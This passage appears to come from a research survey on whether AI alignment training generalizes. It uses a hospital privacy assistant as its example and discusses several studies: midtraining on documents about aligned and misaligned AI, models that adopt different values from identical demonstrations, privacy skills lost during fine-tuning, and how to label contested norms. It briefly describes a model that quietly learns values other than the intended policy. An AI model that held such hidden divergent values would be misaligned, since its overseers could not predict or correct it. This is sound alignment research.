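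Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating the behavior. This suggests that the hospital assistant's training examples should explain why a nurse may see an appointment and an employer may not. The explanation might help in a dental clinic or law court, where the job titles differ but the reasons may still apply.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods carried over to particular tests in experiments on older models. Those results don't establish that alignment training usually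 generalizes well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result for a related method. Training a model on documents about aligned AI produced about the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about misaligned AI. Effects did appear on tests close to the misaligned documents, but they tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

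Models can also learn different things from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read about different specifications of how they should behave, then trained both on identical demonstrations of good behavior. The models could then adopt different values. Similarly, an assistant trained on one set of correct hospital answers could learn either to follow the written policy or to protect patients. Both lead to the same answers until a policy fails to protect someone, so a developer would need to test a case where they conflict.

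Further training may erase even a skill that carries over. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to respect privacy norms. A hospital that retrained its assistant to write friendlier messages would therefore have reason to repeat its privacy tests.

### Settled and contested norms

When raters disagree, they may be making different assumptions about the facts. One might assume that Hale has allowed an employer to ask about appointments, while another assumes that Hale has not. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that clarifying ambiguous details improved models' privacy judgments by up to 13.3% in precision and 22.3% in recall. Someone building a test could likewise supply the missing fact and ask the raters again.

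If informed raters then agree, the norm is probably settled enough to label. Almost everyone would accept that Hale's nurse is allowed to know when to prepare Hale's treatment. The developer can train the assistant on such cases and test whether it applies the same norm to patients and wards it hasn't seen.

If informed raters still disagree, the norm itself may be contested. Suppose seven of ten say that the pharmacist who prepares Hale's drugs may see the appointment, and three say otherwise. Labeling the case "permitted" by majority vote would erase the disagreement. The developer could keep the 7-to-3 split and train the assistant to report that opinions differ, but the assistant would still have to answer the pharmacist or refuse.

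The hospital can settle the matter in practice by having the records officer decide. A program can then check whether the assistant follows that ruling, but not whether the ruling is fair to patients. The label should therefore record who made the ruling and when, so that nobody mistakes the ruling for a general fact about privacy.

Johnson and colleagues raise a related concern about training AI systems to follow today's values. People already disagree about those values, and treating them as the right ones could hold back moral progress. Johnson and colleagues prefer to train the systems to reason well and let institutions keep revising the values.

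Lan suggests handling changes in norms by updating the lists of required and restricted information, which could differ for each organization. This is straightforward once an organization has made a decision. If the hospital later stops pharmacists from seeing appointments, it can change the label. But an assistant trained on the old label will keep answering pharmacists' questions about appointments until someone retrains it or gives it the new policy.
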